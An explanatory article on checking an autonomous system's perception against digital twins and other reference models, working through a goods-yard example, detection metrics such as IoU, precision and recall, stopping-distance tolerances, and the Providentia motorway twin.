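# Using digital twins and domain models to check whether an autonomous system represents its environment correctly

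## What is compared with what

An autonomous system, such as a driverless vehicle or a warehouse robot, uses software to turn raw sensor data into an *internal representation* of its surroundings, which may be a list of objects, a map or a prediction. The part of the system that steers and brakes works from this representation alone. The representation can be wrong even when every component runs normally. For example, the camera can deliver a sharp image and the software can process it on time, yet the result can omit a person in plain view.

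Engineers can guard against such errors by keeping a second description of the same place, drawn from separate sources, and comparing the two. The second description may be a *digital twin*, roughly a virtual copy of a particular thing or place that incoming data keep up to date. It may also be simpler, such as a survey map, a 3D scan, a set of rules about where vehicles may drive, or a table of how often people cross the road at each hour. All of these are *domain models*, also called representational models, which are explicit models of the place where the system works. The one used as the standard of comparison is the *reference*.

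### The yard, the list and the reference

For example, automated tugs might pull trailers between a warehouse and loading bays in a goods yard where people also work on foot. A fixed camera on a mast overlooks the main lane. An *object detector*, a program that finds and labels objects in images, turns each picture into a list of objects, such as people and forklifts, with their locations. The tugs receive the list and slow down or stop for the people on it, so a tug that relies on the list will not brake for a person who is missing from it.

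The yard's operator wants to know whether the list matches the yard. No program can compare the two, because a program compares only data, and its only data about the yard are measurements made by an instrument or a person. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) contrasts this with ordinary software monitoring, where the monitor can often read the state it has to check. The measured state then serves as *ground truth*, the best available measurement of what is really the case. In perception, whether an object exists is itself in doubt. With effort, people can establish ground truth for the yard beforehand by surveying the lane with an instrument or marking the people in a thousand stored images by hand, but they cannot do this for every frame while the tugs are running.

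Cheng and colleagues sort a detector's wrong outputs into four kinds: an object it fails to report, a "ghost" object that does not exist, a wrong class, and a wrong size. In the yard, these would be a missed person, a phantom person, a person listed as a pallet, and a person whose outline is far too large or too small. None of these errors is directly visible during operation, so they can only be detected indirectly. Engineers can compare the output with another sensor's, test it against domain knowledge such as Newton's laws, look for jumps over time, or monitor the inner workings of the neural network. A reference model of the yard supplies domain knowledge and, if it has its own sensors, a second source of measurements.

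So the check compares the list with the reference, since it has no direct access to the yard itself. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person is in the lane, there are few enough possible results to enumerate.

| Object list | Reference | If a person is there | If nobody is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | person | both right | both wrong |
| nobody | nobody | both wrong | both right |
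| nobody | person | the detector missed a person | the reference is wrong |
| person | nobody | the reference is wrong | the detector reported a phantom |

A monitor can access only the two left-hand columns. Each row is compatible with two different states of the yard and contains no information that distinguishes them.

The comparison finds nothing when the list and the reference agree. This is fine if both are right, since the tugs then behave as intended, but the comparison also misses any error they share. Suppose the reference gets its information about people from a second camera on the same mast. A low evening sun blinds both cameras as a worker crosses the lane, so the list and the reference both show the lane empty. This is a *common-cause error*, in which one cause produces the same mistake in both the list and the reference.

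Disagreement between the detector and the reference is more informative than agreement, but it does not by itself show which of them is wrong. Suppose the reference locates people by radio tags in their safety vests. If a worker crouches behind a pallet and the detector misses them, the tag reveals a real error. But a vest hanging on a fence post produces the same pair of readings when nobody is in the lane. The detector may also mistake a life-size figure on the side of a trailer for a person, or correctly list a visitor who has no tag, and in both cases the reference shows nobody there. A monitor that always blamed the detector would be wrong in two of these four cases.

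Two accounts that differ about a quantity can both be wrong, whereas on a yes-or-no question one of them must be right. For example, if the list gives a person's distance from the mast as 12 metres, the reference gives 14 and the true distance is 17, the list is off by 5 metres and the reference by 3. Small differences between the two are always present because clocks are never perfectly synchronized and every measurement varies a little. Only a difference beyond a stated tolerance therefore counts as a *mismatch*.

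### Models, shadows and twins

Almost any of the domain models above can serve as the reference. Vendors and researchers most often use the name "digital twin", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Digital Twin* (Grieves and Vickers, 2017) traces the idea to a slide that Michael Grieves showed at the University of Michigan in December 2002, in a talk on managing a product from design to disposal. The slide showed a real space, a virtual space, a link carrying data from the real to the virtual, and a link carrying information back. Grieves called this the Mirrored Spaces Model and then the Information Mirroring Model, before John Vickers's term "digital twin" became the lasting name.

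Early digital twins represented machines. In *The Digital Twin Paradigm for Future NASA and U.S. Air Force Vehicles*, Glaessgen and Stargel (2012) addressed a problem with certification. Future aircraft and spacecraft would have to be lighter, carry higher loads and last longer in harsher conditions, but existing methods relied on statistics about materials and on the assumption that test conditions resembled flight conditions. They proposed giving each vehicle a very detailed simulation linked to its health-monitoring system, its maintenance history and the fleet's records, so that the simulation would mirror that vehicle's life.

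Grieves and Vickers went further, asking for a full description of the product, "from the micro atomic level to the macro geometrical level". They also separated the twin *prototype*, which describes a type of product and can exist before any example of it, from the twin *instance*, which stays linked to one specific item throughout that item's life. Only an instance is useful for checking a detector, because a model of a typical goods yard can't show whether a particular yard has a bollard beside bay 4.

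Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, object to both of these older definitions. "Fully describes" would disqualify most existing twins, which cover only some aspects of their originals. Glaessgen and Stargel call for the "best available" models, but Mertens and Denil prefer the most appropriate ones for the job. In the yard, for example, a tug may need the fence's position to within a few centimetres, but it doesn't need a model of the asphalt's atoms. *Fidelity*, how closely a model reproduces the states and behaviour of the real thing, is worth increasing only where it serves the model's purpose.

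The definition that best suits this task comes from an industry body, the Digital Twin Consortium (2020), which defined a twin as a virtual representation of real entities and processes, "synchronized at a specified frequency and fidelity". Under this definition, whoever builds a twin must state how often it updates and how closely it follows the original. A twin of the yard that updates every night may be reliable for locating container stacks but useless for locating people. The Consortium's current *Digital Twin Definition* describes an "integrated data-driven" representation with "synchronized interaction", but still includes frequency and fidelity.

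Interaction is where the definitions still part company. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, proposed to sort virtual representations by the direction in which data flow without human help, and Fuller, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Digital Twin*, reproduce their definitions in full. Applied to the yard, they come out as follows:

| Name | Yard to model | Model to yard | Example |
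|---|---|---|---|
| digital model | by hand | by hand | a surveyor redraws the map after a fence moves |
| digital shadow | automatic | by hand | tag readers update the positions of people on a screen |
| digital twin | automatic | automatic | the same readers update the model, and the model's output stops a tug |

Kritzinger and colleagues found few publications on twins in this strict sense and rather more on models and shadows. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) still uses the strict sense, treating two-way interaction as central, and adds that a twin must be able to predict. In late 2025, Villegas, Macchi and Polenghi's *Digital twins in manufacturing* found no generally accepted definition even within manufacturing, after a systematic search of that field's literature.

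Checking a detector depends on the data flow from the yard to the model. A reference that receives fresh data and is only read from is a shadow in Kritzinger's scheme, and it can reveal a missed person as well as a twin could. If a mismatch automatically halts a tug, the reference becomes a twin in the strict sense, but its picture of the yard is no better. The broader 2020 definition is therefore adequate here, under which a digital twin is a virtual representation of one particular thing or place that data keep in step with the original at a stated rate and level of detail.

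It matters whether the model updates at all. Mertens and Denil distinguish a base model, which stays as its makers left it, from a twin, which is adjusted over its working life using data from the real system. They point out that physical systems, unlike software, keep changing after deployment through maintenance, wear and user mistakes. A static survey map of the yard is accurate on the day of the survey but becomes less accurate as the yard changes.

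A static model is also limited in the errors it can catch. With a map of walls, kerbs and racking, a monitor can reject a reported person whose position lies inside a brick wall or four metres above the ground. It cannot detect that a person is missing from the list, because the map contains no people. Static models therefore work mostly against phantoms and misplaced objects. They can reveal a missed object only if it is a fixture, such as a bollard that the map shows in full view of the camera but the list omits. Catching a missed person requires live data about people.

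A twin is also no help if it models the wrong thing. A twin of a tug, of the kind Glaessgen and Stargel describe, would follow its battery, brakes and steering, and could show that its stopping distance has grown, but it would contain nothing about who is standing in the lane. That requires a twin of the yard, and there is less experience with twins of that kind. The British government and its National Digital Twin Programme have agreed to the *Digital twin definition* (2025) by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The full text, *Digital Twin (official)* (2025), treats twins of components and machines as proven technology in industry, though hard to integrate, and calls twins of environments "currently unproven technology".

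That verdict covers everything up to whole cities, so it may be too harsh for one yard with one camera. But the underlying difficulty is the same at any size. A machine has its own wiring and sensors, while pedestrians, loose pallets and visiting lorries usually don't transmit their positions. The document also calls for the physical system to remain safe when its connection to the twin fails. If the reference fails in the yard, the operator should lose only the ability to check the detector.

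Grieves and Vickers' Reflectivity Test is a simple way to judge whether a twin is good enough. An observer asks for the status of any aspect of a product, such as an odometer reading, and the twin passes if it gives the same information as an inspection of the real product. For the yard, the observer would ask where the people are at this moment, then go and look. In 2017 Grieves and Vickers judged progress on this test to be "in its infancy". The test compares the reference with the yard. Comparing the list with the reference is a separate check, and the result of either check is little evidence about the other.

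A *world model* can also cause confusion. It is a learned model that predicts how the surroundings will change, and if the autonomous system acts on those predictions, the world model is part of what needs checking.

### What the detector reports, and how to score it

The other list in the comparison comes from a detector. For each object it finds, a detector typically outputs a *bounding box*, a *class* such as "person" or "forklift", and a *confidence* value for that class, according to *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025). The box is a rectangle in the image, defined by four numbers. These are either the coordinates of two opposite corners or the centre coordinates, width and height; *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) gives both notations. The numbers are in pixels, but a tug needs the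 object's position in metres, so a further calculation uses the camera's position and lens to convert the box into a place on the ground.

Confidence scores usually run from 0 to 1, but they need not behave like probabilities. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a mobile robot that surveys its environment, does not assume that they do and proposes grouping detections by score and measuring what fraction of each group is correct. If only seven in ten detections with scores near 0.9 are correct, those scores are too high. Even a perfect result would not show whether the detector had missed something, such as a person, because only the objects it reports have scores.

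To count errors, engineers must first decide when a reported box and a true box refer to the same object. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Suppose a person fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the right size but 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low. The boxes share 30 × 90 = 2,700 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,700 = 5,300, so the IoU is 2,700 / 5,300, or about 0.51. This detection only just passes the common threshold of 0.5, even though the box may look nearly right. Narrow objects such as standing people lose overlap quickly when a box is shifted sideways.

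Above the threshold, a reported box is a *true positive*. A reported box with no partner is a *false positive*, in the yard a phantom, and a true object with no partner is a *false negative*, a missed object. Each true object can have one partner only, so if the detector draws two boxes around the same worker, one of them counts as a phantom. Two ratios follow, in the form that *Label-free cell counting and viability prediction with brightfield imaging and deep learning* (2026) and most other work on detection gives them:

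- *Precision* = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of reports that are correct.
- *Recall* = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real objects that the detector reports.

Suppose a set of hand-marked images of the yard contains 20 people. The detector reports 18, and 16 of these match a real person, so it has reported 2 phantoms and missed 4 people. Precision is 16/18, or 0.89, and recall is 16/20, or 0.80.

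Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is no use here because it requires a count of the places where the detector rightly reported nothing. As *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) notes, images carry no labels for regions without an object. Another common summary is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *TargetFinder* (2026) suggests plotting it against the confidence threshold to find a good balance. The F1 score in the example is 0.84, and a detector with 5 phantoms and 2 missed people would also score 0.84 after rounding. The two detectors would be very different for the people in the yard, because a phantom makes a tug stop for no reason, while a missed person may be run over.

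The operator can trade one error for the other by moving the confidence threshold below which the system discards a detection. With a lower threshold, the system reports more phantoms and misses fewer people. Precision and recall are therefore meaningful only at a stated threshold, and for safety the relevant threshold is the one used in the yard. *Zephyron* proposes counting encounters as well as frames, since a person in view for ten seconds at ten frames a second appears in a hundred nearly identical images. If only frames are counted, a detector that finds that person in 80 of those images has the same recall as one that finds 80 of 100 different people.

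All these figures depend on true boxes, which are not available in live operation. The reference has to stand in for them, so its errors can raise or lower the scores. Suppose that the reference lacks 2 of the 20 people. If the detector also missed those two, 16 of the 18 people in the reference have a match, and recall appears to be 0.89 when it is really 0.80. If the detector found them, two correct detections are counted as false, and precision appears to be 14/18, or 0.78, when it is really 0.89.

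## Setting what the system must get right, and how precisely

The twin of the yard can be reliable for locating container stacks but useless for locating people. Calling it "faithful" therefore means nothing until someone has specified its purpose, the properties that matter for that purpose, a tolerance for each property, and the *validity domain*, which is the range of conditions and uses for which tests have shown the model to be accurate enough.

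The philosopher Wendy Parker argues for testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Testing whether it is true makes little sense, because modellers simplify on purpose and usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false. Adequacy, as *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) explains in detail, depends on who uses the model, how and in what circumstances, as well as on how closely it resembles the real thing. A screen showing tagged workers may be adequate for a supervisor who wants to know who is still on site, but not for a program that compares it with the detector's list ten times a second. Parker also separates success on one occasion from reliability across a whole type of use. If the twin placed every worker correctly on one afternoon, that is only weak evidence that it will do so through a winter of night shifts.

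Engineers had built much of this into a definition four decades earlier. Schlesinger, Crosbie and colleagues (1979), in *Terminology for model credibility*, compiled a standard vocabulary for the Society for Computer Simulation. They defined validation as substantiating that a computer model, inside its domain of applicability, has "a satisfactory range of accuracy consistent with the intended application". The definition has three parts:

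- The *domain of applicability* covers the conditions in which someone has tested the model, compared it with reality as far as possible and judged it suitable. If the operator has tested the yard's twin only on dry days, rain is outside its domain.
- The *range of accuracy* is the agreement that those tests demonstrated, for example that the twin placed workers within 0.2 metres of their surveyed positions.
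- The *intended application* determines whether that accuracy is satisfactory. An error of 0.2 metres may be fine for stopping a tug and far too large for coupling it to a trailer.

The committee had separate terms for what a model's builders hope for: the "domain of intended application" and the expected "level of agreement". If an operator intends the twin to work all night but has tested it only until dusk, the intended domain includes hours for which there is no evidence. The committee also distinguished validation from *verification*, which establishes that the program correctly implements the description it is based on. A program can pass verification and still display an outdated map if that description is wrong.

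Mertens and Denil conclude from the definition that a model must be validated again for each new purpose and for any use outside the tested domain. Its users must decide how accurate it needs to be for their decisions. Mertens and Denil also cite a more practical test from the simulation specialist Averill Law, who calls a model valid if it leads people to decisions similar to those they would make after experimenting on the real system. By this test, a tug in the yard that relies on the reference should brake at about the same moments as a tug given people's exact positions.

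### Accuracy and fidelity

A detailed recent attempt to spell out such requirements concerns air traffic. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a twin of en route UK airspace for training and testing AI air traffic controllers. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, define *accuracy* as how closely the twin matches ground-truth data, and *fidelity* as how realistically it represents the airspace. They divide fidelity into completeness, resolution and plausibility. The same distinctions work in the yard:

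| Quality | What to ask | In the airspace | In the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | How close are the values to measured ones? | error in an aircraft's predicted altitude | a worker's position is 0.3 m off |
| completeness | Are all relevant components and attributes there? | controllers' instructions as well as radar tracks | visitors without tags are missing |
| resolution | Is there enough detail? | one radar position every 6 seconds | one tag position a second, while a person walks 1.5 m |
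| plausibility | Does anything break a physical law or expected behaviour? | an impossible acceleration | a worker moves 20 m between two frames |

Keane and colleagues note that the same techniques can sometimes measure both accuracy and fidelity, but separating them is still useful. If radio tags locate every employee to within 10 centimetres but visitors wear no tags, the reference is accurate but incomplete. The gap will not show up in an average of position errors, because a visitor missing from the reference has no position error.

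Keane and colleagues make these qualities checkable with an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a general claim to specific evidence. Their top claim is that the twin has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses. Six statements of context define the vague words in this claim, including "sufficient" and "intended uses", and set the limits needed to judge whether the twin is complete. For example, they exclude military and police aircraft except where these affect civil traffic, and they allow a simplified picture of the busy lower airspace around London's airports.

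Four lines of argument support the top claim, covering the data pipeline, the virtual environment, the program that predicts aircraft trajectories, and the AI controllers that use the twin. The team attaches evidence, assumptions and justifications to the 11 main claims they contain. It compares the pipeline's data with the real world, the twin's replay of past flights with the pipeline's data, and the predictions with the replay. Checking in stages makes it easier to locate an error, but each result is only as good as the ones before it. For example, the replay and the predictions both reduce each flight to one position every 6 seconds, so comparing them cannot show how much accuracy is lost. The team measures that loss separately by drawing straight lines between the replayed positions and calculating how far the original radar points lie from them.

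The team also splits its claims by manoeuvre and aircraft type, since a good overall average can hide poor predictions for one type. For a descending Boeing 737-800, the twin's single best prediction must at least beat BADA, the industry's standard model of aircraft performance. The twin also generates a range of possible descents, which the team compares with the range of real ones. It sets no fixed threshold for this comparison, because BADA gives only one answer and so provides no benchmark. For the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 31.8 seconds, which is roughly how far the values in one would have to move, on average, to match the other. The team judges such results by whether the distributions look similar and whether the figures improve on those from its earlier models. That is a reasonable way to make progress,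 but an improved model may still not be good enough. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin, and describe the framework as a map of the evidence they need to produce.

A claim for the yard could be much smaller: "In daylight, the twin places every worker on the main lane within 0.2 metres of their true position." The evidence might be 200 surveyed positions. The assumption might be that every worker wears a working tag, and the justification might be that an error of 0.2 metres leaves enough room to stop.

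### What a model may leave out

Wilson, Hurley and colleagues (2024), in *Foundations for Digital Twins*, say that a twin represents something "relative to some granularity". Their example is a twin of a vehicle that includes the engine but not the pistons. They add that fidelity depends on more than the number of parts, since a twin that tracks an engine's temperature and weight has higher fidelity than one with the same parts that tracks only temperature. For a tug in the yard, a circle on the ground may be enough to represent a person's shape, but not when the person is carrying a ladder.

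The detector and the reference may also sort what is in the yard into different categories, and a program then needs a mapping between those categories to compare the two. Suppose the detector reports people, forklifts and pallets, while the tag system records employees, drivers and visitors. "Employee" and "visitor" both map to "person", so the comparison cannot check which of the two someone is. When a forklift passes, the tag system reports a driver but the detector may report only a forklift, which looks like a missed person. The operator could add a rule that a tag inside a forklift's outline belongs to its driver, but the rule would also hide the detector's failure to report a worker standing right beside the forklift. Positions need a common definition too, because the detector may estimate where a person's feet are while the tag is on their chest.

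Wilson and colleagues recommend *ontologies*, shared vocabularies with defined logical relations, so that separately built systems can exchange data. One yard may need only a page of mapping rules. Someone still has to decide what counts as a person, and rules cannot settle this completely. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) note that developers of learned detectors usually specify "pedestrian" with examples, because necessary and sufficient conditions capture only part of the concept. The yard's examples should therefore include people who are crouching, lying down or riding a scooter.

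*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) separates the *concept specification*, which lists what the system must perceive, from the *performance specification*, which sets the range, timing and permitted uncertainty for each situation. It derives both from an analysis of what could go wrong where the vehicle will operate.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

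Precision and recall count every phantom and every missed object equally. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car that misses a parked vehicle 50 metres away in the next lane, which lowers recall exactly as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres straight ahead. They propose to measure each error by the braking it would require or cause. For a stationary object, the required deceleration is

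*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*)),

where *v* is the vehicle's speed, *R* the distance to the object and *t* the reaction time. Take a tug moving at 2 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. If a person stands 11 metres ahead, the tug needs to brake at only 0.2 m/s², so a brief miss does little harm. At 3 metres it needs 1 m/s², and at 2 metres it needs 2 m/s², which may be more than its brakes can deliver.

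For a missed object, Kaul and colleagues record the hardest braking that would have been needed at any moment. For a phantom, they add up the speed the vehicle would needlessly lose while the phantom lasted. They tested three perception systems on two public driving datasets, and 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Counting errors could also rank the systems wrongly. On one dataset, CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its phantoms would have caused about a third less needless braking because they did not last as long. On the other dataset, AB3DMOT's phantoms would have caused less.

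These scores can rate a missed car as critical even when it is not in the vehicle's path, because the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes and road layout. This was the case for about 90% of the missed cars rated critical on the first collection. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify a system as safe.

The direction of an error also matters. The tug brakes early if the list places a person too near, and late if it places them too far away. *USC* (2022) therefore requires the reported object to cover the real one completely and be no farther away. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares scores with collision rates in simulation. Mean average precision, the usual summary of detection performance, had an absolute correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate, while a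 combined score that includes the *USC* requirement reached 0.925. The same group designed the combined score, so an independent test would be valuable.

Liao and colleagues also found a problem that could affect the yard, where a fixed camera supplies distances to moving tugs. They evaluated a system that adds roadside sensors to a vehicle's own. With lidar, which measures distance by laser, the extra sensors raised the ordinary precision score, judged from the vehicle's viewpoint, from 57.0 to 67.5. A version of the score that penalizes placing objects too far away rose only from 55.1 to 55.8. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the vehicle.

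Researchers agree less about whether some classes of object should carry more weight. *USC* argues that none should, because a vehicle should avoid hitting anything. Hoss and colleagues describe work by Salay and others in which the importance of a misclassification depends on what the vehicle does next. For example, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is harmful if the vehicle takes less care around cyclists. The second approach suits the yard better, because a tug may be allowed to pass close to a pallet but not to a person.

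### Stopping distance and tolerances in the yard

The yard's tolerances follow from how a tug stops. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) gives the basic condition, that a vehicle's longest stopping distance must not exceed the distance at which it is certain to detect an obstacle. The vehicle covers part of that distance while it is still computing. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) uses a car's delay and guaranteed minimum braking to work out which objects the car must perceive. The guaranteed minimum is the right figure for a tug too, because a tolerance based on average braking may be adequate on most days but too loose when the tug is pulling a heavy trailer.

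Suppose a tug travels at 2 m/s, starts braking 0.5 seconds after the camera takes a picture, and then slows at 1 m/s². A person walks straight towards it at 1.5 m/s. A real operator would take these figures from brake tests and the relevant safety standards.

- During the reaction time, the tug travels 2 × 0.5 = 1 m.
- While braking, it travels 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 m, which takes 2 seconds.
- In those 2.5 seconds, the person walks 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 m.
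- The operator wants 1 m of clearance at the end.
- The list may place the person up to 0.5 m too far away.

The total is 8.25 metres, so the list must include a person by the time they are that far from the front of the tug. Assuming that people stand still would have given only 4.5 metres.

Before the tug brakes, it and the person approach each other at 3.5 m/s, so every extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 0.35 metres to the distance at which the person must be visible. We can use this to calculate how many frames the detector may miss. *The missing link* (2021) gives a similar calculation for a car whose braking is interrupted when its perception fails. In its example, a five-frame interruption at ten frames a second is long enough to be hazardous. If the yard's detector can take five frames to list a new person, that person must be in clear view from 8.25 + 1.75 = 10 metres. Where a container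 blocks the view, the tug has to slow down instead. If people are certain to be on the list only from 6 metres, the same calculation limits the tug to about 1.4 m/s.

The operator can now write down what the list must get right:

| Property | Tolerance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| people on foot within 10 m of a tug | on the list within five frames | the tug needs 8.25 m |
| distance from the tug | at most 0.5 m too far or 1 m too near | too far delays braking; too near causes an early stop |
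| time from picture to braking | at most 0.5 s | each further 0.1 s costs 0.35 m |
| class | a person never appears as something the tug may pass closely | employee or visitor makes no difference |
| walking speed and direction | not required | the calculation already assumes 1.5 m/s towards the tug |
| phantom people | at most two needless stops per tug per shift | the main cost is lost time |

The table applies only under the conditions it assumes. If someone runs towards the tug at 3 m/s, the distance rises from 8.25 to 12 metres. If instead a heavy trailer halves the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the distance rises to 13.25 metres. The operator must either exclude such cases, for example by limiting loads, or use the worse figures in the calculation.

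These tolerances limit how far the list can differ from the yard itself, but a monitor can only compare the list with the reference. Suppose the reference can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, and its clock can differ from the camera's by up to 0.1 seconds, in which a person walks 0.15 metres. The reference may then be up to 0.35 metres off. If the list places a person no more than 0.15 metres farther away than the reference does, the list is certainly within its 0.5-metre tolerance. If the difference exceeds 0.85 metres, the list is certainly outside it. Between those values, the list could be within tolerance or outside it. Reducing the reference's total error to 0.08 metres would narrow this uncertain range to between 0.42 and 0.58 metres, so the reference needs to be much more precise than the list it checks.

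## Building a reference that does not share the system's errors

A reference that locates people to within a few centimetres is still of little use if it misses them at the same moments as the detector. The operator therefore needs to know where the reference gets its information, as well as how accurate it is.

### Sources of a reference

The simplest source is a survey or 3D scan of the site. A surveyor can measure walls, kerbs, racking and slopes in one visit, and the result needs no power or network afterwards. It contains no people, so it helps mainly with detecting phantom objects. The scan stays accurate until someone moves a fence, and is then wrong at that spot until the next survey. Rescanning after each layout change therefore makes more sense than rescanning once a year.

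Fixed sensors on masts, buildings or ceilings can record people as they move, including visitors without tags. Most of their cost comes after installation. *Economic Analysis of Smart Roadside Infrastructure Sensors for Connected and Automated Mobility* (Kloeker, Joeken and Eckstein, 2023) estimates the cost of equipping all 8,610 road junctions in Cologne and running the equipment for 15 years. The total is €0.58 billion with cameras alone (about €67,000 per junction), €0.72 billion with cameras and radar (€84,000), and €1.36 billion with cameras and lidar (€158,000). With cameras and lidar, operation accounts for 77% of the total, mostly for maintenance and hardware upgrades every four years.

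Commercial roadside perception systems vary widely in quality. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Roadside Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested three of them at an intersection on a closed site in Michigan, where a pedestrian carried a satellite receiver accurate to a few centimetres. By day, a lidar system never missed the pedestrian, while two systems with fisheye cameras had miss rates of 5.4% and 20.8%. At night, the first camera system never missed the pedestrian but had a false-positive rate of 47%, counting any position more than 1.5 metres off as false. The second had a miss rate of 38%. Average delays ranged from 48 milliseconds to 1.7 seconds. A test with one pedestrian at one intersection is too small to rank the products, but it shows that an operator can't assume a purchased system is better than the detector it is meant to check.

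Fixed sensors also drift. Suppose a camera 6 metres above the yard locates people from the angle at which their feet appear. If its mast tilts back by 0.1 degrees, the estimated position of a person 10 metres away shifts by 4 centimetres, but that of a person 30 metres away shifts by 27 centimetres. The second error by itself exceeds the 0.2 metres allowed earlier for the yard's reference.

Other vehicles are a third source. *Intelligent Transportation Systems Using External Infrastructure* (Creß, Bing and Knoll, 2021) surveyed 52 test sites, including a 3-kilometre stretch of motorway in Antwerp that relied on data from vehicles instead of roadside sensors. Such reports cost little if the vehicles already carry sensors and radios, and a passing tug may detect someone hidden from the mast by a container. But reports are available only when a vehicle is nearby, and they quickly become outdated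 as people move. A software update can also change the accuracy of a whole fleet at once.

Aerial images offer the clearest view because vehicles rarely hide one another from directly above. *The highD Dataset* (2018), a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, has the further advantage that drivers did not notice the measurement and so drove naturally. Drone recording requires a flight permit, travel to the site and an experienced pilot. Each recording covers only the minutes of the flight, so it can support a test but cannot check a detector all winter. Hoss and colleagues describe projects that use drones or helicopters to assess fixed sensors, which can then serve as the everyday reference. They say any such reference must be better than the system under test, by standards that depend on the purpose.

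### Providentia on the A9 motorway

Providentia, a research system near Munich, combined several of these sources. Its two gantries were about 440 metres apart, and each had eight sensors (Krämmer, Schöller and colleagues, 2019, *Providentia*). In each viewing direction, one camera covered the near range, another the far range, and two radars covered the left and right sides of the road. The fields of view overlapped, so at least two sensors covered every part of the stretch between the gantries.

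The software builds the digital twin in five steps:

1. A neural network draws boxes around the vehicles in each camera image. The radars output positions and speeds directly.
2. The software turns each box into a position by extending a line from the camera through the middle of the box's lower edge until it meets the road, which it treats as flat.
3. A tracking filter follows the vehicles separately for each sensor. It allows for missed detections, and starts a new track only after two detections in a row.
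4. A computer at each gantry merges the tracks from its own sensors.
5. A central computer merges the results from both gantries into one list, with a position, velocity, type and identifier for every vehicle.

The twin can update between 5 and 15 times a second, depending on which neural network it uses. Krämmer and colleagues chose a slower, more accurate network and reached 5.4 updates a second. They also sent the twin to a self-driving research car. The car's own lidar measurements became sparse beyond about 80 metres, and the twin extended the car's view to as much as 400 metres.

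To measure the twin's accuracy, the team needed the true positions of ordinary cars, which carry no receivers. The team photographed the road from a helicopter once a second, at a height of 450 metres and a resolution of 6 centimetres per pixel. A second neural network found the cars in these images, and a lidar model of the road surface helped convert the detections into positions accurate to within centimetres. The resulting two minutes of data contained 2,139 observations of cars. The team paired each car in the twin with the nearest plausible car in the aerial data and measured the distance between them. To calculate precision and recall, it projected the twin's cars onto the photographs and counted the errors by hand.

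| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| position error (root mean square) | 3.31 m |
| along the road | 3.27 m |
| across the road | 0.53 m |
| half of all position errors | below 2.16 m |
| 95% of position errors | below 6.55 m |
| precision | 99.38% |
| recall | 97.42% |

Much of the error along the road arises because the twin places a car at its front or rear, depending on the camera's view, while the aerial data place it at its centre. For cars averaging 4.6 metres long, this difference accounts for about 2.3 metres of error. The remaining errors were largest midway between the gantries, where the camera views the road at a shallow angle, so a small error in that angle shifts the estimated position a long way. Krämmer and colleagues warn that vibration and temperature changes can spoil even a careful calibration unless someone keeps correcting it.

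About 55% of the missed cars were at the edge of the covered area, where some were probably just out of view. Leaving out the edge would raise recall by about 1.4 percentage points.

These are good results for a motorway, and the twin reliably placed cars in the correct lane. But the test took place by day in medium traffic, and included only cars because the aerial network couldn't recognize trucks. It also used only the cameras, which located vehicles more accurately than the radars in daylight, so the results don't cover darkness and bad weather, when a system needs radar. Nor did the test compare the twin with a vehicle's own detector, so we don't know whether the two would miss the same cars.

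Providentia has since grown. *Framework for Quality Evaluation of Smart Roadside Infrastructure Sensors for Automated Driving* (Kloeker, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a total of 75 cameras, radars and lidars, and *SGTA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system later extended to urban intersections.

### Estimating the scene from many vehicles

*Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference that draws on nearby connected vehicles and roadside stations, which already have a standard message format for broadcasting the objects they detect. If *n* vehicles and *k* roadside stations cover the same spot, they can provide up to *n* + *k* separate detections of a person there. Some pedestrians and cyclists could also transmit their own location, for example from a phone.

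A program would match different vehicles' detections of the same object and merge them into a "common environment model", an estimate of what is really on the road. It would then compare each vehicle's list of detections with this model. If a vehicle's list lacked a pedestrian the others had reported, the program could hand control to a backup system.

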